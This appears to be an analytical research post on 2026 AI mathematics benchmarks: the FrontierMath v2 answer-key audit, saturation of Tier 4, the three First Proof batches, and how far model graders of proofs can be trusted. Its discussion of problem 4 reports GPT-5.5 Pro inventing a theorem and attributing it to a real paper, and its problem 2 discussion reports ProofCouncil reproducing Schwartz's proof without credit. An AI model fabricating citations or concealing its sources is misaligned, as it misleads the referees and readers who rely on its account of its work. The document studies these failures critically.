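The effect is clearest for GPT-5.5 Pro, whose score nearly doubled between April and June 2026 without a new version of the model. In April, OpenAI published a Tier 4 score of 39.6% (19 of 48 problems). For v2, Digital Applied quotes a score of 78.0% (32 of 41) from LM Council, a third-party leaderboard.

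Removing seven problems accounts for only a little of this increase. If all 19 solved problems stayed in the set, the score would be 19 out of 41, or 46%. The rest comes from 13 additional solved problems. Epoch repaired at most 12 of the problems that count towards the score, so the audit left at least one of the 13 unchanged. The April and June scores come from different runs, and a model doesn't solve exactly the same problems each time.

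Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, solved 36 of the 41, or 87.8%, which is 10 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro scored on the same test. The record's apparent rise from 40% in April to 88% in June is much larger, at 48 points in under two months, but about 38 of those points, or four fifths, are the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro's two scores.

Those 10 points amount to four problems. In the case most favourable to Fable 5, it solved everything GPT-5.5 Pro solved and four more. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way up. So the Tier 4 scores don't establish that Fable 5 was better. In Tiers 1–3, Digital Applied gives GPT-5.5 Pro 87.7% and Fable 5 87.0%, which is effectively a tie.

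The correction also makes earlier progress look faster. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 13% on the old Tier 4 and 19.5% when Epoch AI tested it on v2. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came six and a half months later, scored 58 points higher than GPT-5 Pro on v2 but only 27 points higher on the old test, because the faulty problems reduced the measured gain by about half.

For this reason, Epoch AI's statement that rankings on v2 are similar is only partly reassuring. An answer key with many errors can still produce the right ranking, but the gaps between models' scores will be wrong, and judging whether progress is sudden depends on those gaps.

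### Could the review have favoured the models that did it?

According to abvx, GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors. If so, a model on the leaderboard influenced which answers counted as correct.

This could have helped GPT-5.5 in two ways. First, if a model kept giving a wrong answer, reviewers might be persuaded to adopt it, and the model would then score a point for its mistake. Second, GPT-5.5 could have benefited even without making a mistake, because a model can usually detect a wrong stored answer only if it can solve the problem. Errors in problems that GPT-5.5 could solve would get fixed, while errors in problems that only a rival could solve would stay in the test, and the rival would continue to lose points on them.

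Epoch's main safeguard was a full human review of the flagged problems before it published new scores. This protects against a model's wrong answers getting into the answer key, but it doesn't catch errors that no model flagged.

The scores allow a rough check. If the repaired problems are about as hard as the sound ones, the share of sound problems a model solved on the old test should predict its score on v2.

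| System and tier | Solved on the old version | Predicted score on v2 | Actual score on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 6 of 48 | 19–21% | 19.5% |
| AI co-mathematician, Tier 4 | 23 of 48 | 74–79% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 17 of 48 | 55–59% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 19 of 48 | 61–66% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 152 of 290 | 88–94% | 87.7% |

Digital Applied notes that the old score of the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system, came from a run without the usual limits on computation. The new scores of the AI co-mathematician and GPT-5 Pro match the calculation. The two versions of GPT-5.5 scored 12 to 17 points higher than predicted on Tier 4, as we would expect if the review had mostly found errors in problems that GPT-5.5 could solve.

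This is weak evidence, though. Those points amount to five to seven problems, and luck or different test settings could explain them. In Tiers 1–3, where the audit repaired ten times as many problems, GPT-5.5 Pro did no better than predicted. The top model in Tier 4 after the correction came from Anthropic, not OpenAI, so any advantage was too small to decide the ranking.

A better check would be to have another company's model repeat the review and see whether it flags the same problems. Comparing scores on only the problems the audit did not change would also help, since repairs could not have raised any model's score on them.

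### From under 10% to 88%

In another comparison that circulated in June, The Decoder contrasted two Anthropic models on Tier 4, Fable 5 at 88% and Claude Opus 4.5 at below 10% in early 2026. The 88% is on v2, but the earlier score is almost certainly from the old version, since v2 didn't exist in early 2026. Epoch later tested some older models on v2, including recent Claude Opus models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

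The change of test matters much less here. A score below 10% on the old version means at most 4 of 48 problems, and 4 of 29 sound problems is still only 14%. The correction can account for about 5 of the roughly 78 points. A weak model gains little from a corrected answer key because it rarely solves the faulty problems.

The comparison is also misleading because it skips at least three models that came between the two (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8). In OpenAI's April table, Opus 4.7 scored 22.9% on the old version, or 11 of 48, which is 35% to 38% of the sound problems. Digital Applied reports a score of 56.1% for Opus 4.8 on v2. On a roughly common scale, Anthropic's models went from at most 14% to about 37%, then 56%, then 88%.

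The last step is the largest, at 13 problems, or 32 points with a standard error of about 9, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But it is a jump for Anthropic rather than for the field, because GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 78%. Epoch AI had noted in May that Claude models were usually weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, and that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had nearly closed the gap. Some of the rise is therefore Anthropic catching up in an area where it had lagged.

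The delay before Fable 5's public release also makes the gain in June look more sudden than it was. Fable 5 is the public version of a model called Mythos, and Epoch AI reports that selected partners received a preview of Mythos in late March. Anthropic therefore had an early form of the model before OpenAI published its table with Opus 4.7's 22.9%.

### Saturation

The corrected Tier 4 lasted less than four months as a test of the best models.

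| Date of score | Model | Tier 4 (v2) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.1% | Digital Applied |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 78.0% | Digital Applied |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | Epoch AI |
| 30 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Epoch AI |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | Epoch AI |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% | Epoch AI |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | Epoch AI |

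GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* declares the test saturated. Epoch's best run of the model used only the medium reasoning-length setting. A month later, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 problems.

GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score also suggests that few errors remain in Tier 4, even of the kind that the spring review might have missed because models at the time couldn't solve the problems. FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key unless it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Epoch AI had made no further corrections by early December 2026.

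Weaker models' scores still vary widely on the same 41 problems. In summer and autumn 2026, Qwen3.8 Max scored 46%, Kimi K3 39%, Mistral Large 4 27% and Grok 4.7 17%. The test can still measure how far these models are behind, but it can no longer rank the leaders. One problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, and by Wilson's method even a model that solves all 41 could have a true success rate as low as 91%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by a single problem, a gap that could easily reverse in another run.

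Saturation also hides the next jump. GPT-6 Astra solved four more problems than Fable 5, but its 98% score would be the same whether it was slightly better at mathematics or so much better that it would have solved 30 harder problems had the test included them. Early in a test's life, a change in the rate of progress changes the slope of the score curve. Once the leading models score 100%, the curve stays flat, even if a model after GPT-6.1 Sol is a huge advance.

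GPT-6 Astra's limits show up only on harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave it the 68 open Erdős problems, with a $300 budget for each. It solved 3% of them.

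## First Proof: unpublished results graded by referees

Unlike FrontierMath, First Proof requires a complete written proof that specialists will accept. Its organisers ran three batches of ten problems, in February, June and October 2026, and the best public models working without a harness solved two, then five, then seven. These scores are hard to compare because every batch had new problems, and between batches the organisers changed how they chose the problems, who ran the systems and how they marked the answers.

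### Batch 1: ten questions and no referees

Abouzaid and colleagues took the first ten questions from their own research. They had an unpublished proof for each, roughly five pages or shorter. Most of the questions were lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger results. In early February they published the questions, posted encrypted answers and gave everyone until 13 February to try. They didn't mark the attempts, and they warned that ten questions without a marking scheme shouldn't count as a benchmark.

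Question 6 illustrates the level of the problems. It concerns a network of n points with lines between some pairs of them. If each point is given a number, the stretch of a line is the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set of points is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers are, the lines inside the set have at most a fraction ε of the network's total stretch. The problem is to determine whether there is a positive constant c such that every network has an ε-light set of at least cεn points, for every ε between 0 and 1. If lines join every pair of points, the lines inside a set of s points can have up to s/n of the total stretch, so the largest ε-light set has about εn points. Networks without that symmetry are harder to analyze.

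Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests. During the week, amateurs and professional mathematicians built harnesses in which several models looked for each other's mistakes, and together they solved one more. Google DeepMind and OpenAI did much better, with systems that nobody outside the companies could run.

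Google's entry was Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report pasting in each question unaltered and running two versions of the agent, A and B, on different base models. A final prompt instructed Gemini to check each proof line by line and write it up to journal standards. Both versions returned no answer to the same four questions. The group then asked mathematicians, some with ties to Google, to judge the answers to the other six, counting an answer as "correct" if it was publishable after minor revisions.

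OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives five of them a high chance of being correct. The company also believed its answer to question 2 at first, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

| Question | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | Experts accepting Aletheia's preferred proof | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
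| 2 | correct | correct | 4 of 4 | withdrawn |
| 4 | no answer | no answer | – | probably correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question | 4 of 4 | probably correct |
| 6 | no answer | no answer | – | probably correct |
| 7 | wrong | correct | 3 of 3 | not claimed |
| 8 | inadequate | disputed | 5 of 7 | not claimed |
| 9 | correct | correct | 4 of 4 | probably correct |
| 10 | correct | correct | 2 of 2 | probably correct |

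Neither company claims questions 1 and 3, so between them they have credible proofs of eight.

Aletheia's score of six counts the better of two attempts at each question. On its own, version A solved four, and version B solved five if its disputed proof counts. Version A's attempt at question 7 relied on the claim that a space has an even Euler characteristic (a number computed from its shape) whenever some symmetry swaps all its points in pairs. The claim requires the space to be finite in a suitable sense, which version A didn't prove. None of the seven experts found an error on question 8, but they disagreed about whether the sketchy passages needed more than minor revisions.

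### Why nobody could verify autonomy

The organisers wanted proofs without any human mathematical ideas, but they couldn't enforce this, and it was unclear what counted as a human idea. Feng and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who asks an AI system to clarify a technical point, and the system then produces a more rigorous argument. The reviewer has contributed no mathematics, but only an expert would have known which point to ask about.

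OpenAI's staff asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising. They passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT, and for some questions they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training that week. It solved questions 9 and 10 at the start, and OpenAI estimated that it solved at least three more as training continued, so no single version solved all five. OpenAI conceded that the process wasn't as clean as a controlled evaluation.

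Google reported no human involvement except in choosing between versions A and B. Feng and colleagues admit that this choice drew on their own expertise, and they call human selection among attempts a potentially huge advantage. They published the raw prompts and outputs. They also emailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, which rules out copying from the official answers. But outsiders couldn't run Aletheia to check whether it would repeat its results.

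The companies' eight can't be compared directly with the public models' two, because the eight combines the best attempts of at least three systems, partly chosen by experts, while the organisers gave each public model one try. The fairer figure is the four or five for a single version of Aletheia, which on ten questions is only 1 to 1.5 standard errors above two. Scientific American lists better unreleased models, better internal harnesses and undisclosed human help as possible reasons for the gap, but the February results can't separate them.

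### Batch 2: the organisers run the test

For the second batch, the organisers set up a foundation and did the testing and marking themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a formal benchmark. *Nature* described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians.

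The problems now came from outside mathematicians, along with proofs of up to eight pages. One expert checked each human proof. Before the test, the contributors also wrote a statement about what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard it had been to find.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on several settings of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. To prevent leaks, they used an arrangement under which the providers keep no data. The organisers dropped two candidate problems at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and for the other a model searched and found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers kept.

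That zero is partly a product of the screening, which was meant to remove problems with standard or nearly published solutions, so it is a poor starting point for measuring progress. The organisers couldn't screen with GPT-5.5 Pro because no provider offered it without data retention. It later solved five of the ten problems. The rise from zero to five is less of a leap than it looks, because GPT-5.5 Pro belongs to the same generation as the strongest screening models and took 39 minutes per problem on average, longer than the screening had allowed.

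Only code that called publicly available models could enter. This excluded systems like Aletheia, but it meant the organisers could run everything themselves. They started each entrant on a fresh cloud machine, gave it the ten problems and collected its answers within 24 hours, with no further interaction. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three entrants were university harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness were built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had failed all ten problems in screening.

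About 30 referees met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three of them read each solution, which carried a random animal name in place of its system's, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts:

- "Essentially flawless" meant that any disagreement was about style.
- "Minor revisions" meant a few errors that were easy to correct.
- "Major revisions" meant that the strategy might work but needed significant repair.
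- "Reject" meant that the strategy wasn't clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a specialist to fix the gap without checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't be graded below minor revisions, however bad its citations were.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
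|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Random equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattices | no answer | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
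| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Operator algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Momus's single pass probably understates it, because its developers found signs of timeouts that had corrupted the run.

The time humans had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and GPT-5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth of MIT had found the proof for problem 4 in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it, and no system came close. Human time and the systems' results agreed only on problem 7, which its contributors had settled in an afternoon and all four systems passed.

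### Three of the problems

Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved in a 2025 paper that a paper strip one unit wide must be longer than √3, about 1.73, for its ends to be joined after a half twist. This settled a conjecture from 1977. Problem 2 is his variation on this result. The strip now consists of triangles that may change shape as it is twisted and joined, as long as each triangle's edge on the strip's border gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the lower limit on the strip's length.

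In his proof, Schwartz first finds two straight segments across the strip that end up perpendicular to each other, in one plane, without crossing. He then compares the piece of strip between them with its image to show that the length must exceed √3. Finally, he slightly adjusts a band that folds flat into a triangle, which gives valid bands with lengths as close to √3 as desired.

He chose the variation so that a model couldn't just quote his theorem. It would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. The three systems that passed all translated it. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, down to the term "T-patterns" and the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. The UCLA solution cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's, which a referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called "pretty shocking".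 GPT-5.5 Pro cited him only as background for the second half. Momus quoted the theorem directly and failed, because the theorem covers only paper that keeps its shape.

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution at once for the missing credit. It passed because the grading rules didn't allow a lower score for correct mathematics. The solution included some original work, a construction from six triangles in the second half that surprised the referees. But Schwartz had estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The pass on problem 2 is evidence that ProofCouncil can solve such a problem when it knows the proof, but the missing citation makes it look as if it succeeded without that knowledge.

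Problem 4 concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never increase the area of a surface. Guth's proposition limits how small the first box can be. If its shortest side is much shorter than the second box's, then either the product of its two longest sides or its volume must be at least a certain size, which depends on the second box. His main new idea was to study the region outside part of the first box, because that region has extra topology that restricts the possible maps.

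GPT-5.5 Pro's solution opens with a "Quoted Theorem" that is practically the statement to be proved, and attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. No such statement appears there. The rest of the solution is a trivial deduction from this invented theorem. Momus began with two false inequalities. They can't hold at every size, because doubling every side of both boxes multiplies the left-hand sides by 16 and the right-hand sides by 32. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951, made some progress beyond the published literature and was clearly labelled as unfinished. All four received the same verdict, although an honest partial result is much more useful to a mathematician than a fabricated citation.

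Problem 5 went better. It describes something like a string with fixed ends whose bumps smooth out the way heat spreads, while random noise shakes it everywhere and an infinitely sharp push acts wherever its height is zero. The question is whether such a string can settle into more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Standard methods fail because the push is too irregular. The contributors needed four to five weeks and people from two specialities to prove that there is at most one.

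ProofCouncil found a different proof. Its first lemma bounds the accumulated effect of the push, using a recent tool for controlling sums of many small random contributions. The bound is strong enough to treat the push as a small disturbance to a simpler string that has no push and whose equilibrium is a known Gaussian distribution. After any finite time, the disturbed string's distribution has a density relative to that Gaussian, which is a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the one the contributors had used. A classical argument then shows that the equilibrium is unique. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless and complained only about the exposition.

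GPT-5.5 Pro alone also claimed a complete proof of problem 5. It cited a theorem that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for all of them, and closing that gap was the main difficulty. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

### Whether ProofCouncil solved six or seven

ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because requests to OpenAI's servers kept failing until the harness ran out of time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and attributes the range to answers on the borderline of minor revisions. The published verdicts are unambiguous, with six passes, three failures and one missing answer.

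Seven is still a reasonable estimate of what ProofCouncil could do. GPT-5.5 Pro, its main component, solved problem 6 on its own, as did the UCLA harness. On the other nine problems, ProofCouncil received verdicts at least as good as GPT-5.5 Pro's. The organisers also treated the systems somewhat unequally, since they obtained GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to problem 6 on a separate retry. They found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned "essentially flawless" on that problem.

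ProofCouncil's graded result in June was six problems solved, though seven is a well-supported guess. First Proof used seven as its baseline in October, when it announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in June.

### What the extra computation bought

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) explains how the harness works. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, the author, writes a proof and keeps notes. Another copy, the critic, looks for gaps and sends back comments. Between rounds the author can ask a "council" of Gemini, Claude and GPT models questions, or have a program check a calculation. The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, but the harness wipes its memory every third round. A proof counts as finished only when a critic with no memory of the earlier drafts also accepts it.

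The fresh critic proved important on problem 10. The critic with a memory accepted seven different drafts, but fresh critics rejected all of them. The referees later asked for major revisions, so the fresh critics were right. They were wrong on problem 8, where one accepted a proof that the referees rejected. On problem 3, the critics rejected every draft of a solution that the referees passed.

Excluding problem 6, ProofCouncil solved six problems, and GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four of them, all but problems 3 and 5. In problem 3, several weights add up to 1 and each is switched on independently with probability p, so the expected total is p. The problem is to find every p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This fails at p = 0.4 with three equal weights, because the total reaches 0.4 only if two or more are on, which has probability 3 × 0.4²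 × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a new family, p = 2/k with k at least 6. The contributors' own proof covers every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Neither answers the question completely, so ProofCouncil passed on problem 3 for a partial answer that was correct and partly new.

ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro. Of that, $215 went to the four problems that both systems solved, $1,025 to problems 3 and 5, and $1,945, most of the total, to the three that it failed. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro but passed the same five problems, which is a reason not to credit computation alone for better results.

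Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, at an average of about $213 per problem across all their trial runs. Of the 21 attempts the researchers had reviewed, 5 were complete solutions, 2 were promising and 8 made useful partial progress. In two others, ProofCouncil had solved an easier version of the question. The critic in ProofCouncil works from the same reading of the problem as the author, so it can't easily catch that kind of mistake.

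### Batch 3: penalties for wrong answers

The third batch, in October 2026, raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages. Referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Scores could also be negative, which First Proof (2026) describes as an incentive to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

Suppose, for example, that a correct proof scores 1, a wrong proof scores −1 and no answer scores 0. Submitting a proof would then raise the expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas in June there was no penalty for a wrong proof.

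| System | Main models | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted nothing for five of the problems, so it solved three of the five it attempted. A plain count of solutions treats those blanks like wrong proofs, which the new scoring was supposed to avoid. MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone, even though it was built on that model and a newer one. A difference of three problems could be luck, but together with UCLA's result in June it suggests that ProofCouncil's gains depend on its particular design.

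Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. First Proof reports that Humanize cost about $2,000 in total and that all its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 this time and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. ProofCouncil's two additional solutions therefore cost about $930 each, compared with about $1,500 each in June. ProofCouncil could also use GPT-6 Astra Pro, a more expensive setting than the one OpenAI entered, so its lead may not be due entirely to the harness.

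Citations remained a weak point. In June, referees found missing or wrong references in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions and at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten. In October, they judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten and four of GPT-6 Astra's. First Proof calls this a substantial improvement, though the June figures are for solutions with faulty citations and the October figures are for solutions with adequate ones. The writing was still poor, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

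### Did the systems improve?

First Proof presents the two leading scores as evidence that frontier systems improved between June and October. OpenAI's entry rose from 5 to 7, and ProofCouncil's gain depends on how one counts problem 6. The last column of the table divides each gain by its standard error.

| System | June | October | Gain in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
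| OpenAI's model | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 20 | 21 | 0.9 |
| ProofCouncil, as First Proof counts it | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 20 | 17 | 1.2 |
| ProofCouncil, marked passes only | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 30 | 18 | 1.7 |
| ProofCouncil, without problem 6 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 |

None of these ratios reaches 1.96. The two systems' gains also aren't independent evidence, because both systems rely on OpenAI's models and faced the same problems. If the ten October problems happened to suit those models, both scores would have risen.

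But the changes probably put the newer systems at a disadvantage. The limit on the length of the human proofs rose from 5 pages to 8 and then 12, and longer proofs give a model more places to go wrong. Screening also became stricter. In February the organisers kept questions that public models could solve, but by June they had a set on which GPT-5.5 had scored zero. They expected to prepare the third batch similarly, and if they screened it with newer models, they would have removed more of the easier problems. OpenAI's entry also changed from a Pro model to an ordinary one, at less than a third of the cost. The true improvement is therefore probably larger than two problems, which fits with GPT-6 Astra's clear lead over GPT-5.5 Pro on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

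The same changes make it impossible to treat two, five and seven as a trend. When organisers remove problems that current models can solve, the score mostly measures how far a new system is ahead of the models used for screening. Models could improve rapidly and still score five out of ten each time, because the problems would get harder at the same pace. A sudden high score might come from a leap in ability, or just from a long gap between the screening and the test.

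Rerunning GPT-5.5 Pro on the October problems would give a direct comparison. Its whole run in June cost only $117, and a model from before October can't have trained on those solutions. But referees would have to mark the new proofs, and referees are scarce. The UCLA group went back to the June problems with a later harness, Ansatz. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports passes on all ten, including Guth's problem 4 and the operator algebra problem that no system had passed in June. However, a model marked those proofs, some runs included continued searches, and the human solutions had been public since 10 June.

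## How far graders of proofs can be trusted

Final-answer grading can go wrong if the stored answer is wrong, and a Lean check can go wrong if the problem statement is badly translated. The reliability of proof grading depends on the grader's judgment. First Proof could rely on human referees because it had only about 40 solutions to mark, but larger tests mostly use language models as judges.

A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right proofs it fails. The two need to be measured separately, because a grader can make many mistakes of both kinds and still pass the correct number of proofs overall.

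### How well experts agree

Researchers identify a grader's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, who don't always agree with each other. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts then marked the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. None of the 20 models in the study matched that level of agreement.

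Raw agreement can flatter a grader. If two thirds of the proofs are wrong, a grader that fails everything agrees with the experts two thirds of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a grader that fails every proof. On graduate-level graph theory proofs, *GTBench* (2026) reports kappas between 0.48 and 0.77 for pairs of experts, who had different thresholds for partial credit. These figures are for olympiad and university mathematics, but experts can disagree about research proofs too. Seven experts split five to two over one of Google's First Proof answers. A model that disagrees with a single expert is therefore not always wrong.

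### QEDBench: judges on university mathematics

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of model judges with experts on mathematics above olympiad level. It uses 272 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams in ten fields, at late-undergraduate to early-graduate level. Five models tried every problem, producing over 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral training, spent more than 1,000 hours marking them. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models marked the same proofs on the same scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counts as a pass.

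The table shows three of the seven judges. The figures marked "about" follow from the other columns.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because its mistakes partly cancel out. It accepted slightly more wrong proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro and rejected more of the correct ones.

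Some of the proofs counted as wrong are nearly right, so the acceptance rates are less alarming than they look. The experts gave 0.75 to a proof with one small, isolated mistake and 0.9 to a proof with one small oversight. A judge that gives 0.9 where the experts gave 0.75 has falsely accepted a proof, but the disagreement is minor. The judges are models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better.

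The bias depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted proofs that skipped routine steps in standard integrals, while the models marked proofs down for any missing step. A test's scores could therefore change when its mix of fields changes, even if the judge stays the same.

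Because the problems came from published sources, the group reworded them and had an OpenAI search agent look for solutions online. The agent found solutions to 88 problems and none to 126, and the group set aside the other 58 as unclear. The five solvers averaged 0.826 on the problems with online solutions and 0.809 on those without, with pass rates of 70.4% and 69.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap in average scores at least this large about a third of the time (p = 0.32). No individual solver showed a significant effect either.

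This is decent evidence against a large advantage from solutions on the web. It is weaker evidence against contamination in general, because a problem with no solution online may still have one in a textbook the models trained on. The standard error is about as large as the gap, so a true advantage of 0.05 would fit the data.

### The Ramanujan Challenge: judges on research mathematics

There is less evidence for research-level proofs. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, asked the public to prove formulas for constants such as π. A computer can check such a formula to many digits, so the only doubt is whether the proof works. Eight of the problems had unpublished proofs and two were open conjectures. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137 submissions to the eight problems with unpublished proofs. Human reviewers judged 54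 of the written proofs correct and 30 partial, and found major issues in the other 53.

Three of the smaller current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then graded every submission twice. The first time they worked alone. The second time they had reports from a checking pipeline:

1. A script runs the submitted Python code, builds any Lean code and records failures and unproved placeholders.
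2. One agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code without seeing the proof.
3. A third agent compares the two summaries and lists conflicts.
4. The grader reads the reports along with the submission and gives its verdict.

Both versions had the same spending limit. The next table pools the three graders, which makes 411 verdicts on proofs and 360 on code.

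| | Proofs, alone | Proofs, with pipeline | Code, alone | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Wrongly graded "correct", share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Wrongly graded "correct", share of flawed work | 12% | 8% | 30% | 15% |
| Correct proofs graded lower | 28.4% | 35.8% | – | – |

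Sorani and colleagues report the 7.1% and 4.9% as false positives. Those figures are low partly because they are percentages of all verdicts, including those on correct proofs, where a false acceptance is impossible. The fourth row gives the false acceptance rate as defined above, which is a percentage of the flawed proofs only.

The pipeline clearly helped with code. On written proofs it only made the graders stricter, preventing 9 false acceptances but adding 12 false rejections. Humans rated 39% of the proofs correct, the graders working alone 35%, and the graders with the pipeline 30%. Anyone who adopted the pipeline halfway through a series of tests would see scores drop five points even if the solvers hadn't changed.

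These graders were too harsh, whereas most of QEDBench's were too lenient. The instructions may explain some of the harshness. The human reviewers allowed unproved steps that follow easily from standard methods in the field, but the prompt for the models defined a correct proof as having "no unproven steps".

The human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. Only one person evaluated each part of a submission, and that person consulted AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex. If the reviewer and the AI tools made the same mistake, it would count as agreement.

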